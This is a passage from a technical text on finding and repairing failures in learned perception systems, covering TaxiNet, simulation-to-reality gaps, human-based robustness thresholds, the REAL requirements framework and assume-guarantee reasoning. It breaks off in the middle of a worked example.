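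In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used VerifAI on TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers a taxiing aircraft. Boeing had developed TaxiNet for a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. From each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle.

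*SAVER* (2024), which later used TaxiNet as a benchmark, gives the controller as

steering angle = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the estimated distance in metres and θ the estimated heading error in degrees. An error of 2 m in the network's estimate of p therefore changes the steering by about 1.5 degrees, and nothing in this formula checks whether the estimate is plausible.

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Boeing gave the Berkeley team the network without saying which images it had been trained on, so that the team would not know where the gaps in its training were. The team later learned the training details, trained its own version of the network and repeated the experiments. The results were qualitatively the same, and the published figures come from the repeated experiments.

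The team wrote a Scenic program with six parameters and connected VerifAI to X-Plane, a flight simulator that rendered the camera images and calculated the aircraft's motion:

- distance along the runway, up to 2,000 m
- distance from the centreline, up to 8 m on either side
- heading, up to 30 degrees to either side
- type of cloud, with six options from clear to stormy
- amount of rain
- time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm

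The team had originally varied a tyre mark on the runway as well, but dropped it after finding that its effect was negligible.

An aircraft that starts 8 m from the centreline violates Boeing's requirement immediately, so for these tests the team gave it 10 seconds to get within 1.5 m of the line, then required it to stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds. They chose the ranges so that this was always possible.

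TaxiNet met this weaker requirement in only 55.2 per cent of over 4,000 random runs, and in 9.1 per cent the aircraft left the runway altogether. Failures were common within the conditions the team had set, but these figures don't estimate how often TaxiNet would fail at an airport, because the program made a start at 25 degrees to the runway as likely as a straight one.

### Finding the causes

To find out why TaxiNet failed, the team plotted the robustness score against each parameter. TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. The aircraft also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, with scores near −30. The airport map showed that another runway crosses at about 1,450 m, and in the images both the centreline and the edge markings disappeared there.

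The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am, dark clouds made TaxiNet perform much worse than a clear sky, but at 2 pm they made it perform better. Too much light could not explain the worse performance under a clear sky at 2 pm, because TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time of day. The team compared images from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

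To test this guess, the team fixed the aircraft's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, once with shadows and once with the simulator's shadow rendering switched off. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared without shadows. This experiment would be nearly impossible on a real runway, and it is much better evidence than the plots, in which the time of day changes both the brightness and the shadow.

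Finally, the team reran the failed cases using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so all the failures came from the network's wrong estimates. The best repair could still be elsewhere in the system, such as making the aircraft slow down or hold its course when the markings disappear, just as the braking car in the earlier example could slow down at dusk.

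### Retraining TaxiNet

The team trained three new networks on simulator images, using the same number of images and the same training settings as for the original.

| Version | Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's training set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Random samples from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | Evenly spread samples from the same program | 83% | 0.6% |
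| Specialised | Extra samples from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the original images with more varied ones, which alone raised the success rate by 27 percentage points. The new networks also performed consistently throughout the day. The one-point gap between the generic and Halton versions could easily be due to chance, even with 4,000 runs. The Halton version left the runway far less often, but the study reports only one network of each kind, and networks trained on equally good data can also differ.

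The new networks had an advantage in the tests because their training images came from the same simulator and runway as the test images, with nearly the same distribution of conditions. The original network may have learned from a different distribution. The improvement therefore shows that the new networks learned this test environment better. Only a test at another airport or with a real camera could show how much of the improvement transfers.

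The Halton version still failed at the intersection. For the specialised version, the team took 50 per cent of the training images from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 m, up from 20 per cent, and 35 per cent from the first 400 m, also up from 20 per cent. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed by several metres, and this version did worse than the other new ones along the rest of the runway. The total number of images stayed the same, so the extra ones had replaced images of ordinary stretches.

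The team had chosen these shares by looking at the plots. They also let the cross-entropy sampler search for the generic network's failures. After about 1,200 runs, it had put 79 per cent of the probability between 1,400 and 1,600 m, 16 per cent between 1,200 and 1,400 m, and 5 per cent in the first 200 m. The sampler had found the weak stretches without human help, but somebody still had to look at the map and the images to see that the cause was a crossing runway.

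Retraining on more images may not fix the failures at the intersection. TaxiNet relies on the runway markings being visible to the camera, and at the intersection they are not. If an image contains too little information to determine the aircraft's position, retraining cannot supply what is missing.

Fremont and colleagues consider a 14 per cent failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and stress that TaxiNet was a prototype never intended for deployment. Other researchers have kept using it as a test case, including for mathematical proofs about its behaviour. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), for instance, searches for images that make the network steer the aircraft off the runway, in order to detect and mitigate such failures.

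### Why targeted retraining can backfire

The obvious way to repair a network is to add examples of its failures to its training data. VerifAI supports this as counterexample-guided data augmentation. Its falsifier collects inputs that the network gets wrong in an error table. The user then adds to the training set a random sample of these inputs, the most similar ones, or new inputs generated to follow the main patterns in the table.

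The TaxiNet team also tried this and reported the results in an appendix. They took the generic network, which had an 82 per cent success rate, added 20 per cent more images to its training and validation sets, and trained it for another 20 passes through the data. The success rate rose to 85 per cent with more images from the general program, stayed at 82 per cent with images from the failure distribution that the cross-entropy sampler had learned, and fell to 73 per cent with images of the intersection.

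The appendix doesn't show where the new failures occurred. The generic network already did badly near the intersection, so most of them were probably elsewhere.

An obvious explanation is that the network saw too many intersections. The stretch that supplied the extra images, from 1,350 to 1,550 m, is 10 per cent of the runway, and so supplied about 10 per cent of the generic training images. After the addition, its share was

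(10 + 20) / 120 = 25 per cent

But about 25 per cent of the specialised network's images also came from that stretch, because half of all its images came from a 400 m section that includes it. That network reached 86 per cent, so the share of images from the stretch alone can't explain why one version improved and the other got worse.

The two versions also differed in how they were trained and validated. The specialised one learned from a newly generated set that also covered the approach to the intersection, whereas the other continued training from an existing network. The team kept the general validation set for the specialised version but added intersection images to the validation set for the other too, so any checks during its training would have given too much weight to the intersection and might have missed the decline elsewhere. Chance may also have played a part, and the study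 did not separate these causes.

Continued training can make a network lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) describes how augmentation can make forgetting worse even when all the images belong to a single domain, not only when a network moves between domains. Such forgetting seems likely after training on intersections without visible markings, because a network that learns to rely on other cues there may also rely on them where the markings are clear.

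Targeted data can also work well. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) found in image classification that augmenting selected images consistently beat augmenting the whole data set, and its method also improved an object detector. But the new images had to be generated from real ones. A network trained on a data set enlarged with images generated from random noise did worse than one trained on the original data. The method selects images with features that a network learns slowly. Such images can occur anywhere in the data, whereas the TaxiNet team added images of a single place.

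A team that retrains on counterexamples should therefore also train a second network on the same amount of general data, as in the TaxiNet appendix. Without this comparison, an improvement from 82 to 84 per cent would look like a success for the targeted images, even though general images would have achieved 85. The team also needs to test the new network under all the old conditions, because it may do better at the intersection but worse elsewhere.

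### Repair studies since TaxiNet

More recent studies have repeated this cycle with larger networks, and their results vary widely. *CriticalScenes* (2026) generated photorealistic dangerous traffic scenes and used them to train two driving systems, SparseDrive and UniAD. It then tested both in NeuroNCAP, a separate closed-loop benchmark with potential collisions. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent, while UniAD's fell only from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent.

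UniAD improved considerably in open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with a recorded one without letting the plan move the car. SparseDrive's open-loop error increased, although it crashed much less often than before. Engineers who relied on open-loop tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both.

The study also separated the effect of the new data from that of a design change. SparseDrive chooses among typical trajectories, and the researchers had increased their number from 18 to 27. This change alone raised the collision rate to 57.0 per cent, so the improvement came from training on the new data. Collision rates are probably comparable only within a study, since *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) cites 28.0 per cent for SparseDrive on the same benchmark, about what *CriticalScenes* reports after the repair.

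Retraining on failures also tends to help most in environments where the system has already trained. *X-Fly* (2026) taught simulated drones to follow written directions, then retrained them to recover from their own mistakes. Their success rate rose from 16 to 63 per cent in environments where they had trained, but only from 18 to 41 per cent in new ones.

The examples used for a repair can be wrong. *AeroRSI* (2026), which also concerns drone navigation, looks for a better action at the point where a flight went wrong. It accepts the new action only if the original one is indeed worse and the new one succeeds in two independent flights. Of 1,374 apparent repairs, 837 passed these checks and about two in five failed. The checks require many flights. The first round took 7,611 flights to find failures and another 15,237 to try out possible repairs.

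A scenario must also be solvable. If another car cuts in so late that no driver could avoid it, a network can learn nothing useful from the crash. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) checks that a scenario is solvable by having a rule-based expert with privileged information drive through it. The TaxiNet team similarly made sure that the aircraft could always reach the centreline in time.

The way researchers report results can exaggerate the benefit. *ScenePilot* (2026) saved its driving system at intervals during training, tested the saved versions, and reported the one with the lowest collision rate among those that completed enough of the route. Some of that version's advantage is probably luck and would disappear in new tests.

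After a repair works, engineers need to make sure the failure doesn't return. Repeating exactly the same scene is a weak test, because the new network may have learned only that scene. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) therefore identify the pattern behind a failure, such as two conflicting routes, and have a language model propose variations with different weather, routes or road users. Fixed rules turn these variations into simulations, and the researchers check from the results and by hand whether the original cause is still present.

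### Whether simulated failures happen in reality

Simulators differ from the real world in how they render images, move vehicles and model other road users, a difference researchers call the simulation-to-reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this gap can mislead engineers. It causes false confidence when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm when a failure occurs only in the simulator. A false alarm can waste the team's time, and may also lead them to retrain the network to handle a problem that exists only in the simulator.

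In one survey of 235 studies, only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Many of the others compared images or trajectories, but similar images do not guarantee the same test result.

Four studies provide more direct evidence because they repeated simulated tests on physical machines. Fremont, Kim and colleagues used a full-size car on a test track. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small model vehicle indoors. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) tested a wheeled rover, and *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tested small drones.

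| Study | Failed in simulation and also in reality | Passed in simulation but failed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues, car | 5 of 8 runs | 1 of 15 runs |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues, model vehicle | 0 of 5 runs | 7 of 24 runs |
| *Generalizable Robustness Testing*, rover | 58 of 61 predictions | 28 of 59 predictions |
| *Uncovering Failures*, drones | 4 of 6 faults | Not reported |

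Almost all of the rover's simulated failures also occurred on the physical robot, but nearly half of the tests it passed in simulation failed there. A falsifier run in this simulation would be useful for finding problems, but a search that found none would be very weak evidence of safety.

The car's results look better, though they come from only seven test cases. The team simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road, and varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked and how long they paused. About 2 per cent of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The team chose two unsafe tests, three that were only just safe and two that were clearly safe, and repeated each several times with a dummy. One run ended in a collision. In another, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, although the same test had been safe in simulation, with a minimum distance of 5.85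 m.

The team examined the six unsafe runs and attributed one to a failure to detect the pedestrian, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, and four to the planning software, which kept switching between yielding and driving on. Retraining the detector on better images would probably have helped in only one of the six.

In tests with the model vehicle, the simulator produced both false failures and false passes. A network that steered directly from camera images failed all five simulated runs of a difficult course but completed all five real ones. It had been trained on real images, and the simulated images probably differed too much from them, so retraining it on these failures would have addressed a fault in the simulator rather than in the network. In a second room, the same network passed all three simulated runs and failed all three real ones.

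A second driving system, which detected obstacles with lidar, passed all eight simulated runs of the difficult course but failed four of the eight real ones. The researchers then gave it the true positions of the obstacles, as the TaxiNet team had done with the aircraft's position, and it passed every run, both simulated and real. Simulation had missed the failures because the simulated lidar performed better than the real one. When the researchers inserted simulated objects into the data from the real sensors, the failure counts matched those from the real runs in all these cases. This mixed-reality method needs a physical vehicle and a tracking system, so it cannot replace thousands of simulated runs, but it can check the most important ones.

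According to *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of practitioners at several companies, a simulator that is good enough for testing how a car plans its route may still be unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are difficult or costly to reproduce. In simulation, for example, the aircraft's own shadow confused TaxiNet, but the TaxiNet study included no test with a real aircraft, so it remains unknown whether a real shadow would have the same effect.

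A network may give the same output for a real image and its simulated copy but use different evidence in each. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether the evidence matches as well as the output. For example, a detector might recognise a real pedestrian by their outline and a simulated one by an unnaturally sharp edge, and fog would then affect the two detections differently.

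Physical tests can also show which parts of a simulator need correcting. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) used simulation to find the least risky places to test a car's spinning turns, then compared measurements from the real and simulated cars. The shape of the manoeuvre carried over without adjustment, but turning rates had to be adjusted for speed because the real car peaked at 5.6 m/s and the simulated one at 12.8 m/s. The simulated car also showed sharp sideways accelerations while its body barely rolled, which suggests that its suspension was too stiff.

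Such comparisons are slow. On the test track, eight people needed half a day to set up the pedestrian scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. A team therefore has time to repeat only a few of its simulated tests on a track. It has to include some passes, because repeating only the failures will reveal false alarms but miss tests that pass in simulation and fail on the track.

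## Experiments that set or revise requirements

Some experiments lead a team to set or revise a requirement, whereas retraining usually changes only the network. A requirement may lack a figure, such as how much frost on the lens a pedestrian detector must tolerate, and researchers have obtained such figures by testing people. A team may also learn from a failure that a requirement was too vague to test, or that no machine could meet it. A framework called REAL uses failures in simulation to revise the requirement together with the system.

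### Turning human vision into a threshold

Listing frost as a triggering condition in a hazard analysis doesn't specify how much frost a detector must cope with. Developers can't promise that it will work in any frost, because thick frost hides everything. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) proposed setting the limit where human perception begins to suffer. They demonstrated the idea by adding noise to a street photograph and testing YOLOv4, an object detector, on it. According to a mathematical model of human vision, the noise was invisible to people, but the detector mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car it had missed in the original photograph.

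In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into thresholds that a tester can check. They started with 50 ways of altering an image and kept the 45 that correspond to an entry in CV-HAZOP, a hazard checklist for computer vision. They then dropped those that cannot vary continuously and chose one of the rest for each kind of hazard, which left eight.

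The setting of such an alteration is a poor guide to its effect, because extra brightness helps in a dark photograph and does harm in a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the visual change in each image:

Δv = 1 − VIF

VIF (visual information fidelity) is an established estimate of how much of the original image's visual information remains after a change. Δv is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and 1 if no information is left.

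About 2,000 people on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk saw images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. Each alteration had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images. Five people judged every image, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. This produced 40,000 answers on altered images and 40,000 on originals.

Hu and colleagues sorted the altered images by Δv and set the threshold at the lowest level at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. They calculated one threshold for correct answers and another for consistent answers, meaning that an altered image gets the same answer as its original.

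| Alteration | Threshold for correct answers | Threshold for consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour channels (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The first requirement for frost is therefore that a network must recognise cars in frosted images with Δv up to 0.84 at least as accurately as in clean ones. By this measure, an image with a Δv of 0.84 retains only 16 per cent of its visual information. The second requirement is that the network must give consistent answers for Δv up to 0.91 at least as often as it does for images with hardly any frost. Testers can check the second requirement without labels, because they only compare the network's answers with each other.

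These thresholds are less exact than their two decimal places suggest. For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead of the 0.87 in its table. The two contrast thresholds are also hard to reconcile. Between 0.28 and 0.77, people apparently changed their answers more often without becoming less accurate, which in a yes-or-no task means they corrected about as many mistakes as they made. The gap between the thresholds is more likely due to chance, because the baseline for consistency came from only the least altered 5 per cent of images. The thresholds also depend on the number of participants. With fewer participants, performance has to drop further before the drop is statistically significant, so a small study tends to produce a higher threshold and a stricter requirement.

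The thresholds also depend on the kind of image. The threshold for frost was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs but 0.61 on the small, blurry CIFAR-10 images. A team with a different camera might therefore have to repeat the experiment. Within ImageNet, random subsets with 60 per cent of the images gave statistically indistinguishable curves.

### How networks did against the human thresholds

Hu and colleagues tested 13 networks, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Some shortfalls were large. On CIFAR-10, for example, one network's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent under contrast changes that people tolerate. On ImageNet, all the shortfalls were below one percentage point, and whether a network met the requirements depends heavily on the statistics.

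ResNet50, a widely used network, was right on 99.53 per cent of the original ImageNet photographs and 99.08 per cent of the noisy ones, a drop of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass, the drop plus a safety margin had to be zero or less, but the sum was

0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145

To pass with that margin, ResNet50 would have needed accuracy on noisy images one percentage point higher than on clean ones, or about 100.5 per cent. It may well be less robust than people, but it could hardly have passed this test however well it handled noise. A larger test sample would have reduced the margin, or the requirement could have allowed a small drop in accuracy, such as half a percentage point.

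The requirement also compares a network only with its own results on clean images. In Hu and colleagues' explanatory example, ResNet50 recognises one in three clean images and one in three brightened ones, and so satisfies the requirement for correct answers. A detector that misses most pedestrians in good light can pass in the same way. A braking system therefore also needs an absolute limit, such as a maximum share of failed approaches in each condition.

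Classifying a photograph is simpler than detecting an object, because a detector also has to find where the object is. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the method by splitting detection into locating an object and then naming it:

precision of detection = precision of locating × precision of naming

If neither factor falls when the image changes, the product can't fall either, so a detector that meets both of the smaller requirements also meets the overall one. *Reliability Requirements*, a web page that accompanies the study, contains the proof. A detector can also meet the overall requirement while failing one of the smaller ones, because an improvement in naming can offset a decline in locating.

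Scoring locating and naming separately helps developers decide what to repair. Two person detectors had the same average precision, 0.39, but differed in how well they met the requirements, scored from 0 to 1. The first scored 0.77 for locating and 0.84 for naming, and the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. The developers of the second would do best to work on naming. For emergency braking, the second might be the better choice even without that work, because a car should stop for almost anything solid in its path.

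### Whether human ability is the right standard

People also miss pedestrians, particularly at night, and a machine can sometimes do better. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared 7,718 people with 21 networks on 14 kinds of image damage. Participants again had 200 milliseconds per image, but now chose among 16 kinds of object. No network was as accurate as people over the whole range from intact to unrecognisable, and the gap was widest for blur. But with Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people once Δv exceeded 0.85. *PsyPhy* (2016), an earlier comparison with 24 participants, also found that people did better in most tests but worse in two, one of which involved reduced contrast.

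A requirement set at the limit of human perception would allow a machine to miss things it could detect. In a car, this would be a mistake, because the real-world requirement is to avoid hitting pedestrians, including those no driver would have noticed. Hu and colleagues present human tolerance as a minimum, so a team can require better performance and, for example, add a thermal camera to achieve it.

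That minimum is probably too low because people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, a limit meant to make the comparison with networks fair. A driver can watch the road for several seconds and see the pedestrian move. With more time, people would presumably tolerate more damage to the image, so a network that meets the minimum may not be safe enough for pedestrians.

All 13 networks failed, so the standard might seem too high. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this but kept the requirement, suggesting that networks trained on the full range of alterations might meet it. Shen and colleagues later tried such training on a small scale, retraining a standard network on about 12,000 images. Its average accuracy across all levels of glass blur rose from 46.8 to 64.7 per cent. Its score on an index where 1 means at least as good as people at every level rose from 0.57 to 0.77. The requirement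 was therefore a useful target for the training, though one brief round did not bring the network up to human performance at every level.

Shen and colleagues found that people reacted in much the same way to four types of noise, while most networks handled uniform noise better than Gaussian noise at high noise levels. This supports basing thresholds on human performance, because a team can measure people once and then test the network separately on each type of noise.

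The method's main limitation is that it can't measure a change in a pedestrian's size or clothes. Its measure of visual change suits noise, blur and brightness, which leave every object where it was. Human thresholds are therefore a sensible minimum for how much image damage a detector must tolerate, but they don't determine which people it must recognise or how rarely it may miss them.

### From failures to obstacles in REAL

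*From Failure to Alignment* starts from a system's failures. It presents REAL ("Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn – and Fail") and demonstrates it on a simulated braking system that combines YOLOv5, a learned object detector, with a hand-written controller that brakes when the detector reports a nearby pedestrian.

The first step is to write a grammar for scenarios. The simplest scenarios consist of an actor, an environment and a behaviour, and the grammar lists the options for each, such as an adult or a child, clear weather or fog, and crossing from the left or the right. A search algorithm combines the options, runs each scenario in simulation and favours those in which the car collides, brakes late or brakes needlessly. Like the Scenic programs used for TaxiNet, the grammar limits what the search can find. If the grammar contains no dogs, the search will never test a dog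 running into the road. The REAL team therefore treats the grammar as part of the requirements and extends it when a failure or a stakeholder shows that something is missing.

Engineers then test whether each failure is admissible. They write down which conditions are physically plausible and within the ODD. A failure under these conditions is valid, and the team analyses it further. REAL calls a failure outside them spurious, although the car really does fail. It treats extreme fog as a sign that the domain assumptions need clearer limits, but 50 per cent fog as something a car could plausibly meet.

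The team then places each valid failure in a goal model, a diagram that breaks a goal down into smaller ones until a single component is responsible for each. Here the main goal is that pedestrians can cross safely. It depends on two smaller goals, that the detector always detects the pedestrian and that the controller then brakes, and on the domain assumption that the pedestrian is visible. The model can also include softer goals, such as smooth braking, which an emergency stop would violate.

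An obstacle is a condition that prevents a goal from being met. In the notation of D, S ⊨ R, it is a condition O such that

D, S ⊨ O and O ⇒ not R

The obstacle O arises under the stated assumptions with the present machine, and the requirement fails whenever O arises. Engineers group similar failures and look for the obstacle that causes each group.

The diagram helps separate failures that look alike in the detector's output. If the car misses a child in clear weather and an adult in fog, a list of errors would record both as missed pedestrians. In the goal model, fog undermines the assumption that pedestrians are visible. The child is visible but occupies few pixels, so every assumption is true and the detector fails at its own goal. The team could respond to fog by restricting where the car drives, but it could not realistically limit the car to roads without children.

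Finally, the engineers choose whether to change the training data, the model, the surrounding system, the requirement, or several of these. In REAL, changes to the requirement include changes to the domain assumptions. After a repair, the engineers search for failures again, since the repair may have caused new ones.

### The five experiments

The REAL team ran its scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the small version of YOLOv5. The network had been trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs.

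| Experiment | What varied | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Type of pedestrian, clothing, direction and place | 25 | Unreliable detection of both adults and children |
| E1 | Adult or child | Not stated | Too little confidence to brake for children, more stable detection of adults |
| E2 | Distance and crossing direction | 15 per combination and type of pedestrian | Failures at short distance, including with an adult |
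| E3 | Brightness and contrast of clothing | 15 each | Late braking for at least one brightly dressed adult, unreliable detection of children |
| E4 | 50 per cent fog | 5 per type of pedestrian | Children consistently missed, occasional late detection of adults |

The team inspected these results by hand and derived three obstacles: small pedestrians, poor contrast with the background, and fog. After E2, the researchers suspected that the car failed to stop for a nearby adult because of clutter behind the person, so they varied the clothing in E3. Poor contrast is the least expected obstacle, since a bright coat can make someone harder to see against a bright background. The assumption that "pedestrians are visible" is too vague to cover this because it doesn't mention contrast.

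Each experiment varied one or two factors and kept the others fixed, so it could isolate their effects better than a free search. But that also makes the results better evidence for the analysis of failures than for the search algorithm, since an experienced engineer would probably have thought of factors such as children and fog without a grammar.

### Repairs at four levels

For the model change (M1), the team replaced the small version of YOLOv5 with the medium one. Its mean average precision, a general accuracy score, rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the time per image rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds. Despite the higher score, the car still braked late in short-distance scenarios, which the study attributes to the longer processing time. This explanation is doubtful, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 cm in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, which would rarely decide whether it hits somebody.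 The larger network may have needed more frames to reach a high enough confidence score, or the simulator may have added a delay, but the study didn't test either possibility. Changes to the model and its decision thresholds also led to fewer missed children but more needless braking.

*The data (M2 and M3).* The most successful repair was to retrain the small network on 1,000 labelled instances of child pedestrians. In the scenarios that had failed before, the collision rate fell from 100 per cent to 0 in normal weather, and the share of successful stops in 50 per cent fog rose from 0 to 100 per cent. The new images came from CARLA-BSP, a data set made with the same simulator that the team used for testing. As with TaxiNet, the network was therefore learning its test environment, and it might still miss a real child in fog. The published results also don't show whether retraining made the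 network worse at detecting adults.

In M3, the team labelled 50 failures by hand and retrained the network on 45 of them. The network's confidence increased by less than 5 per cent, and the failures with children and fog remained. The team concludes that a few corrected examples cannot repair a persistent weakness. This seems plausible, but M2 and M3 differed in both the number and the source of their images. To find out how many examples are enough, the team would have to retrain on 50, 100, 200 and 500 images from the same source.

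For M4, the team left the network alone and changed how the car responds to its output. The controller now brakes gently when the detector's confidence is at least 30 per cent and fully when it is above 85 per cent. The car hit the child in 2 of 25 runs (8 per cent), down from 100 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere between about 1 and 26 per cent. The car also stopped every time in the brightness scenarios where it had failed for adults.

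A car that reacts to weaker evidence will also brake more often for shadows and signs. The first version of the system already braked needlessly, and the goal model includes smooth braking, but the results for M4 include no count of needless stops. Without that count, it is impossible to tell whether graded braking improved the system or replaced one hazard with another.

For the requirement (M5), the team specified visibility limits for the ODD, thresholds for processing time and confidence, and the car's guaranteed behavior when the detector's confidence is low. This makes the claim easier to test but does not by itself reduce any collision rate.

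The study concludes that the braking system needed coordinated repairs at several levels. Its figures support this only weakly, because M2 alone eliminated the reported collisions with children in both normal weather and fog. The better argument for M4 is that cautious braking may also help when the car eventually meets a kind of pedestrian for which 1,000 images were never collected.

REAL names the four levels but gives no rule for choosing between them. Human thresholds could supply one. If people can recognise the child in the camera image, the image contains enough information, and better data or a better model may suffice. If they can't, as with the missing markings at TaxiNet's runway intersection, the team should consider another sensor, a lower speed or a narrower ODD before collecting more labels. This would be a rule of thumb, since a network can sometimes use information that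 people overlook.

### What the demonstration can support

The REAL study shows that a team can follow the whole path from a failed simulation to a revised requirement. It covers one learned component in one simulator with a few kinds of scenario. Five runs in fog are enough to notice a consistent failure but not to estimate how often a rare one occurs. No practitioners or other stakeholders took part, although the framework has them decide which failures are acceptable. The researchers set the goals and assumptions and chose the repairs themselves.

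The study also had no second team working without REAL, and the researchers state that they did not try to separate the framework's effect from that of the repairs. A team that noticed the missed children without using REAL could have retrained on the same 1,000 instances and obtained the same network. A fair comparison would give two groups the same faulty system and the same budget for simulation and labelling, then test both results on scenarios that neither group had seen. It would count collisions and needless stops, and check whether the REAL group had written better domain assumptions, since the framework ought to make the most difference there.

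The cycle is not guaranteed to end. M1 shows how one repair can replace missed children with needless braking, and a repair for that might bring the missed children back. A larger grammar will usually reveal more failures, so a long list of them may reflect a thorough search rather than a poor system. REAL leaves open when the process converges. A project will need a stopping rule, such as a tolerable collision rate for each condition, and should agree on it before the search begins.

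### When restating a requirement is an excuse

After E4, the REAL team could have stopped the failures from counting by declaring fog out of scope, and after E1 by requiring the car to detect only adults. An adults-only requirement would be absurd, but excluding fog might have gone unnoticed, because in REAL the engineers who want the system to pass can also write the admissibility test. The REAL team counted 50 per cent fog as valid, but the method doesn't force other teams to do the same.

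A revision is easier to defend if the reason for it doesn't depend on the score of the system that failed. Hu and colleagues took their thresholds from people's answers and did not lower them when all 13 networks failed. They would have had good grounds to change the statistical rule under which ResNet50 needed 100.5 per cent accuracy, because no network can achieve that. The current network's failure to meet a requirement is a weaker reason to change it. The 1,000 new instances showed that a detector of this size can recognise children at a distance, at least in the simulator, so weakening the requirement before M2 would have excused a failure that the team could repair.

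The revision should also change what the car does on the road. The visibility limits in M5 do so only if the car acts on them. Graded braking does change the car's behaviour, but if the requirement becomes "the car brakes in proportion to the detector's confidence", both runs in which it hit the child could count as passes. The team should therefore keep the old scenarios in its test set and report the results under both the old and new requirements, so that whoever approves the system can see the two collisions.

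## Deriving requirements for a component by formal analysis

Engineers can also calculate what a learned component must do. A car's controller is ordinary code and the car's motion follows known physics, so a computer can work through every way the controller and car could respond to the network's outputs and find the outputs that lead to an accident. The requirement for the network is then to avoid those outputs. In the formula D, S ⊨ R, engineers split S into a known part for the conventional components and an unknown part for the network, which they solve for.

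The calculation doesn't need images or a trained network, so a team can do it before collecting any data. It does need a model of everything else, and errors in that model can make the requirement wrong.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Engineers divide the problem using assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes as a fundamental pattern in specifications. They give each component a contract that states what the component may assume and what it must then guarantee. For example, a brake controller might guarantee that the car stops in time, assuming that the detector reports every pedestrian at 35 m.

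Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, apply this to vehicles that steer by camera. They group the controller and the vehicle's motion as M₁, and the camera and the network as M₂. If P is the safety property and A is an assumption about the network's outputs, their rule is:

- if M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds,
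- and M₂ satisfies A,
- then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

Many choices of A would make the first line true, often including "the network is never wrong", but no real network could satisfy that one. The researchers therefore compute the weakest assumption, which allows every sequence of outputs that keeps the system safe and no others. A network keeps the modelled system safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption.

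### A vehicle with three positions

In a simplified example, a vehicle is always at the left edge, in the centre or at the right edge of its lane. At each step, a network estimates the position from a camera image. If the estimate is "left", the controller moves the vehicle one step right. If it is "right", the controller moves the vehicle one step left, and if it is "centre", the vehicle stays where it is. The table shows what happens in each case.

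| True position | Estimate "left" | Estimate "centre" | Estimate "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Moves to the centre | Stays at the left | Leaves the lane |
| Centre | Moves to the right | Stays in the centre | Moves to the left |
| Right | Leaves the lane | Stays at the right | Moves to the centre |

For a system this small, the answer is visible in the table. The algorithm of Păsăreanu and colleagues finds it in six steps, which also work for models with many thousands of states:

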